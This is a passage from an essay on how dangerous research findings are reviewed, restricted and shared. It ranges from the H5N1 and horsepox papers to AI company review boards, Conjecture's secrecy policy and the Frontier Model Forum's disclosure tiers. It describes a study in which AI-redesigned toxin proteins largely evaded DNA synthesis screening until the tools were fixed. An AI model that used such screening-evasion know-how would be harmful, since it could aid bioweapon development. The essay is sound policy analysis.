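One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, thought officials had arranged the meeting so that the board would change its mind. In a leaked letter, which CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes, he complained that the technical experts did the same type of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and would feel the effects of the decision themselves. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. He also wrote that Fouchier had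 told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript, so the board would soon face the same question again. (Osterholm directed the university center that publishes CIDRAP News.)

Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected the charge in a letter reported in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda or suggested other experts, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. The two letters aren't enough to tell whether the agenda was slanted. But Osterholm's complaint about the experts points to a problem for any specialized committee, because the people who understand a technique best usually work with it.

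In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins announced that he and the health secretary had accepted the board's advice. Kawaoka could then publish, but Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper abroad as an export of sensitive technology. Unlike the NSABB's advice, this requirement was legally binding. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he at one point vowed to submit the paper without a licence, then applied under protest and got one in late April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May. Science published Fouchier's in June, about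 eight months after he had submitted it.

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement, but a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. The ruling meant that similar studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had received his licence and so had nothing to appeal against. The appeal court did not decide whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper. The US government used the same kind of law, export control, to suspend Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

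By the time the reviewers saw the papers, both teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his result in public. The NSABB itself concluded that scientists and their overseers should deal with such problems early in a project, before there is a manuscript. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted an independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage, but the Dutch government turned the idea down in 2014 because it believed its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

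### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which as far as anyone knows exists only in two secure laboratories. Other journals had rejected the paper, at least partly because of the security risk, according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018).

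PLOS sent the manuscript to a committee of its editors and outside experts, who unanimously supported publication. They reasoned that the authors had used known methods and provided no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", and that the work might lead to better vaccines.

The Pandora Report article calls this reasoning "woefully insufficient". It argues that the team had solved several new problems in building a virus of this size, and that the solutions would also apply to smallpox. Evans had told the WHO that his work showed someone could do the same with the smallpox virus. The benefits also looked small, because the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine and had no interest in paying for a new one. The word "specifically" matters because a committee that asks only whether a paper explains how to make smallpox can approve one that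 explains how to make a closely related virus.

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans write that they obtained every approval their institution required, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate their paper on synthesizing horsepox. They argue that talented scientists could already piece the method together from earlier publications, and that anyone else would lack the training and equipment to use it. Volker Thiel, the academic editor who handled the paper, likewise argued in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that it made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018). He argued that publishing the process made it technically easier to create smallpox, and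 he called for more transparency and stronger oversight.

As far as is known, nobody has used the paper to recreate smallpox, but that is weak evidence that the committee judged correctly. The danger would come from a rare event, possibly decades later, when the work has become cheaper and easier. Outsiders also can't easily assess a committee that publishes only a short statement of its conclusions.

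### US policy since 2024

US rules would not have stopped the horsepox work. At the time, they covered only federally funded research on a short list of agents. *Risky Business*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a private company paid for the work, the team did it in Canada, and horsepox was not on the US list of dangerous agents.

In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy with two categories of research. Category 1 covers work with agents and toxins on a federal list, if researchers can reasonably expect a result such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and if others could readily misapply that result. Category 2 covers work that could produce a more dangerous version of a pathogen with pandemic potential, or bring back an extinct one. The policy still did not cover private research without federal support.

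The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious) in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. In October 2025, Atanda and colleagues still used the 2024 policy's definitions.

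Both the policy and the order work mainly through funding. Under the order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, but the order doesn't set up a body to censor finished papers. This approach fits the NSABB's advice to act early, but it offers little to AI testers. A test of how well a language model answers questions about a pathogen usually doesn't use the pathogen itself, so it falls outside both categories.

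### The unilateralist's curse

Evans and his colleagues needed only one journal to accept their paper. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis asked whether the paper was a case of the "unilateralist's curse", a term Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg introduced in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when each of several people can act alone, and it takes only one of them acting to affect everyone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

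Suppose that *n* groups have each made the same harmful finding, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 groups hold the same finding and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 groups it is about 92%. The risk is high even though no group is reckless, because the most optimistic group can release the finding on its own.

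Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can compare their reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider that if everyone else has held back, its own optimism is probably a mistake. They can also agree to defer to a collective decision, such as a vote. A review committee makes this remedy routine, but the result depends heavily on how the committee votes.

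Suppose five reviewers are considering a useful paper that poses no serious danger, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection is enough to block the paper, the probability that they block it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If at least three must object, the probability falls to about 6%. A single-veto rule therefore creates its own version of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic reviewer determines the outcome.

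A veto gives better protection against harmful papers than a majority vote. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a real danger, a veto lets the paper through only about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 6% for a majority vote. Which rule is better depends on the stakes and on how many submissions are dangerous. If half of them are, the veto does less damage overall only when releasing a harmful paper is more than about 11 times as bad as blocking a useful one. If one in 100 is, releasing it has to be more than about 1,000 times as bad. That could be true of instructions for a pandemic virus, but it is very unlikely for a jailbreak that the developer can fix within a week.

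All these figures rest on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues rarely do, because they have similar training, read the same papers, hear each other's arguments and may defer to the most senior person. The table compares independent judgments with the opposite extreme, in which everyone always reaches the same conclusion.

| Mistake | Independent judgments | Identical judgments |
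|---|---|---|
| At least one of 10 groups publishes a harmful finding | 40% | 5% |
| Five reviewers block a useful paper, with a single veto | 67% | 20% |
| Five reviewers block a useful paper, by majority | 6% | 20% |

Real groups fall between the two columns. Shared opinions make it less likely that one group will act against the others, but they also make a majority vote less valuable. A vote among five people who always agree is no better than one person's judgment, so a committee gains more from adding someone who thinks differently than from adding another colleague of its current members.

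Committee review can also give the most cautious reviewers an unplanned veto. James Diggans, of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, described this happening with a Microsoft-led study of AI protein design that he had worked on. In his account in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have outsized influence because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. It was also difficult to prove a cautious reviewer wrong, since nobody could responsibly make the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

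Nick Sofroniew had a different experience at the AI company EvolutionaryScale, where the outside experts it consulted agreed fairly easily on whether its protein models were safe to release. He thought this might be because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. Such instructions probably reduce the influence of the most anxious reviewer, but they can also exclude the slow, speculative dangers that worried critics of the horsepox paper. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms on where to draw the line, so that reviewers would at least be arguing about the same thing.

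### Review boards at AI companies

Wasil and colleagues want each AI company to have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would skim each paper, approve the harmless ones and send the company's leaders a written recommendation on the rest. They could advise publishing the paper, withholding it or removing certain details, and might have a two-week deadline. At the publication rates of the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 major decisions to need a full review. They encourage researchers to approach the board at the planning stage, much as the NSABB advised biologists.

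Wasil and colleagues leave each company to decide whether its review board's decisions are binding. They also acknowledge that members might fear retaliation if they oppose a paper that their bosses are excited about. A binding vote would not remove that fear, because the bosses would still control the members' careers. Outside members would have less to fear, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an independent organization might eventually run the board.

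Some companies already have a form of review. Google DeepMind has had a committee that meets every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Anthropic has said that it doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal information hazard review for difficult cases. The statement doesn't specify who conducts this review or whether they can block a paper. The stated test also isn't designed for jailbreaks, which can be very useful to attackers without helping anyone build a more capable model.

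Another proposal from Wasil and colleagues addresses one motive for publishing too early, the fear of losing credit. Researchers would write up a sensitive finding, give it a verifiable time stamp and store it in an encrypted private archive. They would publish it when another team announced much the same result, or after a set period if they chose. The idea goes back to the 17th-century scientist Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs as an anagram so he could later prove he had found it first. This could help an academic worried about being scooped, but if the finding is a flaw in a product, the author also has to tell the developer.

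Company boards can't review what outsiders write, and journal committees often see it too late because many researchers post their papers online as preprints before any journal has reviewed them. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies' workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and put their models and results on their own websites. Anyone who has a jailbreak can also post it on social media without review.

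Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive biology reaches the public through preprints. They used keywords to pick out 2,361 of 52,713 preprints from the server bioRxiv, then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the titles and abstracts of the latest 1,000. It flagged 232. If the other keyword matches are similar, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. This is a rough estimate at best, because human experts did not check the scores on a large scale, and when the model scored the same papers three times, its scores on all 17 criteria fell short of the usual standard of consistency for reliable conclusions. A flag means only that an abstract touches on a sensitive subject, not that the paper would help an attacker. Still, software like this could pick out papers for human reviewers on a server that handles tens of thousands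 of them.

### A committee for rival organizations

A committee for the whole field could consider a weakness in several companies' models without leaving the decision to any one of them, but its members would be hard to choose. Company employees know the models best, but they would learn about flaws in their competitors' products and have an interest in how the public hears about their own. Evaluators know how to test a claim, but many depend on the companies for access to models. Government officials can bring classified knowledge of real attackers, but after the Fable 5 case, someone who finds a weakness may hesitate to share it with them. Academics have fewer commercial ties, though some hold joint posts at AI companies and others may be working on a paper that competes with the one under review.

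Nobody is both expert and fully disinterested, so the committee would have to separate giving evidence from voting. Staff of an affected developer could answer factual questions and correct mistakes, then leave before the vote. The voting members could be academics and security specialists with no current contract with the companies concerned, joined by a biologist when the finding concerns biological weapons. This would answer part of Osterholm's complaint, because the people with the most to gain or lose would not vote. Members would also have to declare who funds them, because a few donors support many of the organizations in the field.

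Someone who finds a flaw should warn the developer at once, and doesn't need a committee's permission to do so. The committee would only have to decide what the public may read and when. If it handled everything, delay would be a serious objection. Fouchier's paper came out eight months after it was submitted, and attackers can do a lot with a jailbreak that stays unfixed that long. For most single jailbreaks, the developer will have fixed the flaw before the question of publication becomes urgent. A committee is better suited to papers whose danger lasts, such as a general method for breaking safeguards or a detailed account of how a model helped beginners with a dangerous task.

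Getting every group to accept the committee's authority is harder. If six of the 10 groups in the earlier example agree to obey a committee that never makes a mistake, and the other four don't, the chance that someone publishes the harmful finding falls from 40% to about 19%, which is still a large risk. The committee would therefore need a way to bring in reluctant groups, and funders might provide one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched a Bio Funders Compact in 2024 to encourage governments, foundations and investors to include a biosecurity review in their funding decisions. AI safety funders could similarly make review a condition of their grants. That would reach most non-profit evaluators and many academics, but not independent testers who fund their own work.

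A committee can be useful even without authority. Wasil and colleagues credit the NSABB's intervention and the researchers' pause with giving governments time to develop new safety standards. The review also led Fouchier and Kawaoka to clarify what their experiments had shown, which changed some members' view of the danger. A small AI safety group that has found something alarming may have nobody to ask except friends who share its views. Advice from a few informed strangers could prevent a bad mistake, whether that would be publishing the finding or withholding it.

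An advisory committee of rivals could reasonably start with a majority vote, a deadline of about two weeks and written reasons for its decision. Reviewers who want details removed should have to name them and explain how an attacker would use them, so that one person's general unease doesn't gradually remove much of a paper's content. If the danger is catastrophic and irreversible, the committee could require more than a majority to approve publication. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions publish anonymized summaries of their decisions, which would let outsiders see whether a committee was consistently too lenient or too cautious.

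## Levels of secrecy and need-to-know access

A review committee normally sees a finding when somebody wants to publish it. Before then, and permanently if the committee says no, the few people who know about the finding need rules on whom else they can tell. Governments use security classifications for this, but AI safety organizations have had to write their own rules. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has published an unusually detailed set.

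### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Staff may not reveal a new technique for training neural networks faster. They may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in a technique somebody else has published, because that would draw attention to it. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or help with weapons, but an organization that handles information about them could use most of the same rules.

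Conjecture explained its reasoning for limiting who knows its secrets in a version of its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that it posted for other researchers. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is only about 74%. With five people at 95% each, it would be about 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is only roughly true, but it shows why adding even a trustworthy person adds some risk.

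Conjecture sorts its projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or everyone at another organization, may know about a private one. Anyone may know about a public one. Employees can tell colleagues that they work on secret projects, but nothing more, and ideally nobody else knows how many such projects exist. If someone asks directly, employees should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

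Suppose an engineer notices that one of her experiments makes a model train much faster. She can ask the coordinator, who has access to every secret and private project, to make the work secret. He should agree unless he can show that the case is too complicated to accept immediately. They then record what the project covers, where any written information about it is kept, who knows about it and who should know. The names go into an access document, and existing files move to a folder that only those people can open.

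The access document also contains a whitelist of facts that members may share more widely. For example, they might tell colleagues that the project needs a lot of computing time, but not why. Everyone who knows the secret must agree to each entry in writing. Anything related to the project stays secret unless it is on the whitelist, and even whitelisted facts are private, so nobody may post them online. The whitelist saves people from having to decide mid-conversation whether a detail is harmless.

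If a project member wants to share the secret with someone new, they first ask the project leader and then inform the other members, who can object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can refuse the request even when everyone else agrees. People who leave the project stay on a separate list, since they still know the secret.

Making information more public is harder. All members and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before it becomes public, all members must agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Each member therefore has a veto, so some useful work will probably stay hidden, as with a review committee.

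A Conjecture employee who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, even if they are a senior leader. Conjecture encourages staff to report accidental leaks quickly so that it can improve the rules. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he decided. For leaks between organizations, Conjecture relies mostly on the damage to the leaker's reputation, which it thinks is enough while the field is small.

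The coordinator is Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. It makes sense for one person to see everything, because otherwise nobody could notice that two secret teams were doing the same work. But Leahy also helps decide what is secret, can deny people access and judges those accused of leaking. If he is accused, the next person in the line of succession judges him, possibly with outside reviewers. That person would normally be his subordinate, so outside review should be compulsory then.

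The policy is also meant to prevent accidents, and Conjecture acknowledges that it would not stop a spy. Staff share secret and private information by talking whenever possible, because written messages can leak. As a result, there are few written records to help investigate a leak or teach new members.

Conjecture still had the policy on its website in September 2025, with small changes. An earlier version named four outside experts Conjecture was considering as trusted advisers on publication, including the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The later version omits the names, although its rules on leaks still refer to the list. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but there is no known public account of what those reviews found, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy prevented leaks or how much it slowed research.

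A group that adopted these rules for jailbreaks would need to change how it adds people, because the developer who can fix a flaw should hear about it immediately, without waiting for every member to consider objections. The group could put each affected developer's security contact on the access list from the start.

### Secret by default

The evaluator Apollo Research has a stricter default. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project begins at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to make the case for doing so. Apollo tells as few people as practical and removes sensitive details from what it publishes. It doesn't specify how many levels it has or who decides when to lower one, so its published norms are harder to copy than Conjecture's. Apollo is seeking formal certification for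 its information security, which would give outsiders some assurance that it follows its own procedures.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, took a similar approach in November 2018, when it announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI wanted its researchers to think without first worrying whether an idea might also help someone build more powerful AI. Two years later it reported that this line of research had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little of the work, other researchers could learn little from the failure, and nobody outside could have pointed out mistakes along the way.

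At the National Academies workshop on computational biology, Anthony Gitter argued for the opposite default, that scientists should share their work openly unless they have a very specific reason to control access. That makes sense for biological software, most of which is harmless. Apollo tests other companies' models for dangerous behaviour, so more of its results are likely to be sensitive, and its clients also have secrets to protect.

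A default matters most when nobody makes a decision. Under Apollo's rule, a harmless result stays hidden if its author is too busy to argue for releasing it. To limit this, an organization could start each project by setting a date when someone must reconsider the project's secrecy level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

An access policy for whole projects is less useful when one project produces both safe and dangerous information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* instead proposed dividing up the contents of each test of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. The proposal came from discussions among experts and reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

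| Tier | Who may see it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question and scientific field; the general method; participants' expertise; the models tested\*; example tasks\*; the method of analysis\*; the main findings\*; the study's limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third parties that help them share information | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; general descriptions of how testers enhanced the model's abilities\* |
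| 3. Private | Those who need the information for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk means the tier may change with the result. A threat model describes who might carry out an attack and how. In the earlier lock-picking example, testers could publish how many beginners opened the padlock with and without the model. They would share a detailed account of how a burglar might use the model's help with trusted experts. If they found a prompt that got around the model's refusal to discuss locks, they would share it with the developer.

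Testers can also tell a trusted network that somebody has found a way to exploit a model, without naming the model or describing the method. This would let other developers start looking for a similar flaw in their own products. The details can go to more people once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time, such as 12 months.

How much evaluators disclose can depend on what they find. Some experts want them to publish more when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that conclusion. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. The public may therefore learn least about the most dangerous models. If a company that normally publishes detailed results suddenly stops, outsiders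 may also infer that it has found something dangerous.

Many of the experts wanted testers to publish how they had enhanced a model's abilities, for example by giving it extra tools, because testers can badly underestimate a model they haven't tried hard to push. Others worried that publishing this would teach attackers to do the same. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that testers might publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent enhancing the model.

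The Forum also gives both misuse and commercial confidentiality as reasons for keeping training data private, so an outsider who is denied the data can't tell whether the company is trying to prevent misuse or protect its business. The Forum doesn't explain who decides which researchers count as trusted either. If each company chooses for itself, a well-connected academic may see detailed results that a capable researcher without connections never hears about.

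### The protein design study and its access scheme

Microsoft and its partners have handed that decision to a separate organization in a case involving companies that make DNA to order. These companies use screening software to check whether an order would produce a dangerous protein, mainly by comparing it with known ones. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a well-known poison, and asked DNA companies to run thousands of the new versions through their software.

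Almost none of them triggered an alarm. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a White House biosecurity official at the workshop advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper describing the result. Horvitz and Wittmann showed it to a few trusted contacts, and the screening companies began working on a fix.

The team then expanded the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins and 10 came from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 redesigned versions. The team worked entirely on computers and never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic, but the team used software to predict which were most likely to work.

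Before the fix, the screening tools recognized nearly all the original proteins but did much worse on the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from the journal Science, says one tool missed more than 75%, which is probably the same result.

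Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 72% of all the redesigned versions, according to Ticong. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early version of the study from December 2024, reports an average of 97% for the versions most likely to work. The second figure matters more because a design that produces a useless protein is no danger even if it gets through. But that figure depends on the software correctly predicting which versions would work, and the fix does nothing about DNA companies that don't screen their orders.

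Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two. The wider study and improvements took longer, and the team kept them confidential for 10 months. Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 member companies and organizations, and explained where to get the updated software. The paper appeared in October 2025. Wittmann said the team had spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it.

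The delay came partly from the disagreement among reviewers that James Diggans described. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The authors then proposed a controlled-access system, and the journal accepted it.

Researchers who want the withheld material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. They give their identity, employer and reason for asking, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the plan also allows IBBIS to release material when the danger has passed, and to transfer its role to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to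 fund the work permanently.

The authors decided what to withhold by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do with the free tools. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, described three tiers in the podcast. The redesigned sequences would save an attacker some effort, and also knowing which of them had escaped detection would save more. The third tier, the complete code, would spare an attacker from building the system. This comparison also showed the authors that they had been too cautious about some details, and they restored a lot of information that they had left out of the 2024 version.

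Alexanian wants most people with a legitimate reason for access to get it. A university or company affiliation helps, but applicants without one can explain why they lack it. If the committee rejects applicants, it gives them a list of reasons, which they can dispute. This makes mistakes easier to correct than under an informal system of trust.

The US government wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012, but nobody had a way to give the details to selected laboratories. The Microsoft team had an easier task because it had already distributed the fix. Few people needed the withheld material urgently, so the team could take almost two years to set up the scheme. A laboratory watching for a dangerous flu strain might need an answer within days.

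IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the people whose secrets it keeps. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft provided the endowment. This probably matters little to a scientist who wants to repeat the experiment, but an applicant who thinks the study is badly flawed might reasonably want someone else to decide. There are no known public figures on how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused.

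Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the scheme again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, whose supplementary data are available only through IBBIS. They tested whether updated tools could recognize short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools did this well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. They warn that such tools will become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins, so an access scheme will have to deal with new findings for years.

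Some people in the field dislike this direction. David Baker, a Nobel-winning protein designer who helped organize the 2023 workshop, and the geneticist George Church want companies to record every DNA sequence they make. But in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), they also urge funders, publishers and governments to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse to withhold new methods. Attempts to order dangerous proteins are also extremely rare. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried. Rarity is a weak argument against caution when one success could kill many people, but it suggests that the authors could have settled some of the smaller details faster.

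### Biosecurity data levels

A scientist who restricts access to one paper can do little to stop an AI company from training a model on thousands of others. Some developers of biological AI have left information about viruses out of their training data for safety reasons. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the data for one protein model. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies' workshop that this made the model worse at some tasks, including ones that matter to vaccine researchers. Anyone who can download such a model may be able to train it further on the missing data, if those data are online.

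*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* therefore proposes restricting the data themselves. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much they would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and new data have separate rules. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but are otherwise unrelated to them.

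Most biological data would remain open. The main concern is data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scientists behind the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post them for anonymous download. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* compares this approach to how hospitals and researchers already handle sensitive health records.

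Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) calls what they endorsed an "entreaty", which suggests that they supported a general appeal to prevent misuse. Their endorsement is therefore weaker evidence that they agree on where each kind of data belongs.

The levels would be hardest to apply during an outbreak. Scientists around the world would want data on a new virus immediately, but the same data might also be the most useful to someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous. Taking weeks to approve each laboratory would lead to deaths, so officials would need to agree in advance on an exception that allows faster access.

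Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies' workshop that managed access to biological AI tools would be expensive, and that small companies and university researchers couldn't afford to run it alone. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by Yassif's organization, also recommends controlling access to the tools.

### What secrecy has cost biosecurity

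Biosecurity researchers have worked under informal secrecy for years, and many complain about it. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours interviewed experienced people in government, foundations, universities and companies, and published eleven of their answers anonymously in *Anonymous answers*. Anonymity let the experts criticize colleagues and funders they might otherwise have been reluctant to offend, though the collection isn't a representative survey.

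When one expert entered the field, they found it hard even to define the problem because nobody would describe it. Another said that people can't set priorities without a detailed picture of the threat, and that the problem is worse for junior staff. Some people in the field say newcomers choose from a short list of approved projects, such as better masks or germ-killing ultraviolet light, because they can't find out what else might be worth trying.

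People who can't see the evidence have to defer to those who can. The second expert said that a few people had gained a lot of power in biosecurity by invoking information hazards. The expert liked most of them, but had seen them make too many mistakes on open subjects to trust their judgment on secret ones. The expert thought their accounts of the threat probably contained serious errors that outsiders couldn't identify. The expert still keeps other people's secrets to be a trustworthy colleague.

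Secrecy can also keep information from the people who need it most. According to another of the experts, the US government gives DNA companies only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, because it worries about the information spreading. The staff who check orders may therefore approve a sequence that officials know is harmful. A good need-to-know rule would prevent this by requiring people to share information with those who need it for their jobs, as well as forbidding them to share it with anyone else.

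Duplicated work is harder to observe, because the people doing it don't know about each other. Under Conjecture's policy, a coordinator can spot two secret teams working on the same problem inside the company, but not a team at another organization, unless the two are already collaborating. Two evaluators at different organizations could each spend months measuring the same dangerous ability, or repeat experiments that the other knows to be useless.

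Other experts in the same collection defended secrecy. One was irritated by colleagues who respond to a frightening paper by writing another that explains exactly how to misuse its findings. Another worried that just discussing what is possible could inspire attackers. But a third thought such fears were exaggerated, because an honest account of how difficult, slow and expensive biological weapons are would put most attackers off. The disagreement is partly about whether the likely attackers are skilled teams or amateurs.

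AI safety has some advantages over biosecurity in dealing with secrecy. Researchers discuss many AI risks openly, and a new tester can study the general principles of jailbreaks without seeing one that still works. Developers can also fix many flaws in days, after which there is much less reason to keep them secret. The problems caused by secrecy will be closer to those in biosecurity when researchers test whether models can help with biological weapons, because the most important details of those tests stay dangerous after the model has changed.

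### Guides, advisers and expiry dates

Written guides make it easier for newcomers to learn what they can discuss. US government contractors have classification guides that tell them when a new discovery must be kept secret, but one of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed said that academics have nothing comparable. Conjecture's five examples of forbidden disclosures serve as a modest guide of this kind. A very specific guide would be a catalogue of dangerous subjects, so the public version should describe kinds of information, with harmless examples, and leave the rest to people who handle such information.

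Newcomers also need someone to ask. Conjecture has a coordinator for this, and people in biosecurity have suggested a hotline for questions such as whether a topic is safe to raise at a conference. Several AI safety organizations could share a hotline that students and independent testers could also use. Whoever answers should give reasons wherever possible, so that callers learn to judge later cases themselves instead of just deferring to another expert.

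Letting a few critics see the secret evidence would help with claims that outsiders can't check. An organization that believes a model is dangerous could show its full results to two or three skeptics, under an agreement that lets them say publicly whether they were persuaded, but not reveal the details. The IBBIS scheme makes something like this possible for the protein study. Critics would be more useful if the organization didn't choose them all, since it may be tempted to pick people who are easy to convince.

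Restrictions also need an end date, partly because secrets rarely last. A secret with a 2% chance of leaking each month has about a 78% chance of lasting a year, but only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments regularly reassess their restrictions as the science changes, and Conjecture's project leaders are supposed to check their access lists every quarter.

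When people are too busy to act, information with an automatic expiry date becomes available, while information with a review date stays secret. Expiry suits an ordinary jailbreak of a model on a company's own servers, since the developer can fix it in time and has a strong incentive to do so. Review is safer for pathogen data, which may be just as dangerous in ten years.

The Forum's example of 12 months falls between these cases. It would allow wider sharing of an unfixed weakness, which puts useful pressure on a slow developer. But waiting a year doesn't protect copies of an open-weight model. Someone should check how many people still use the old copies, and whether newer models have made the dangerous ability common, before the details of such a weakness are shared more widely.

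## Conversations between organizations in a shared workspace

A need-to-know rule is easiest to enforce when everyone who knows the secret has the same employer. Conjecture wrote its policy for its own employees, interns and collaborators, and can dismiss an employee who leaks on purpose. In a shared workspace, people at neighbouring desks may work for rival companies, and no manager has authority over all of them.

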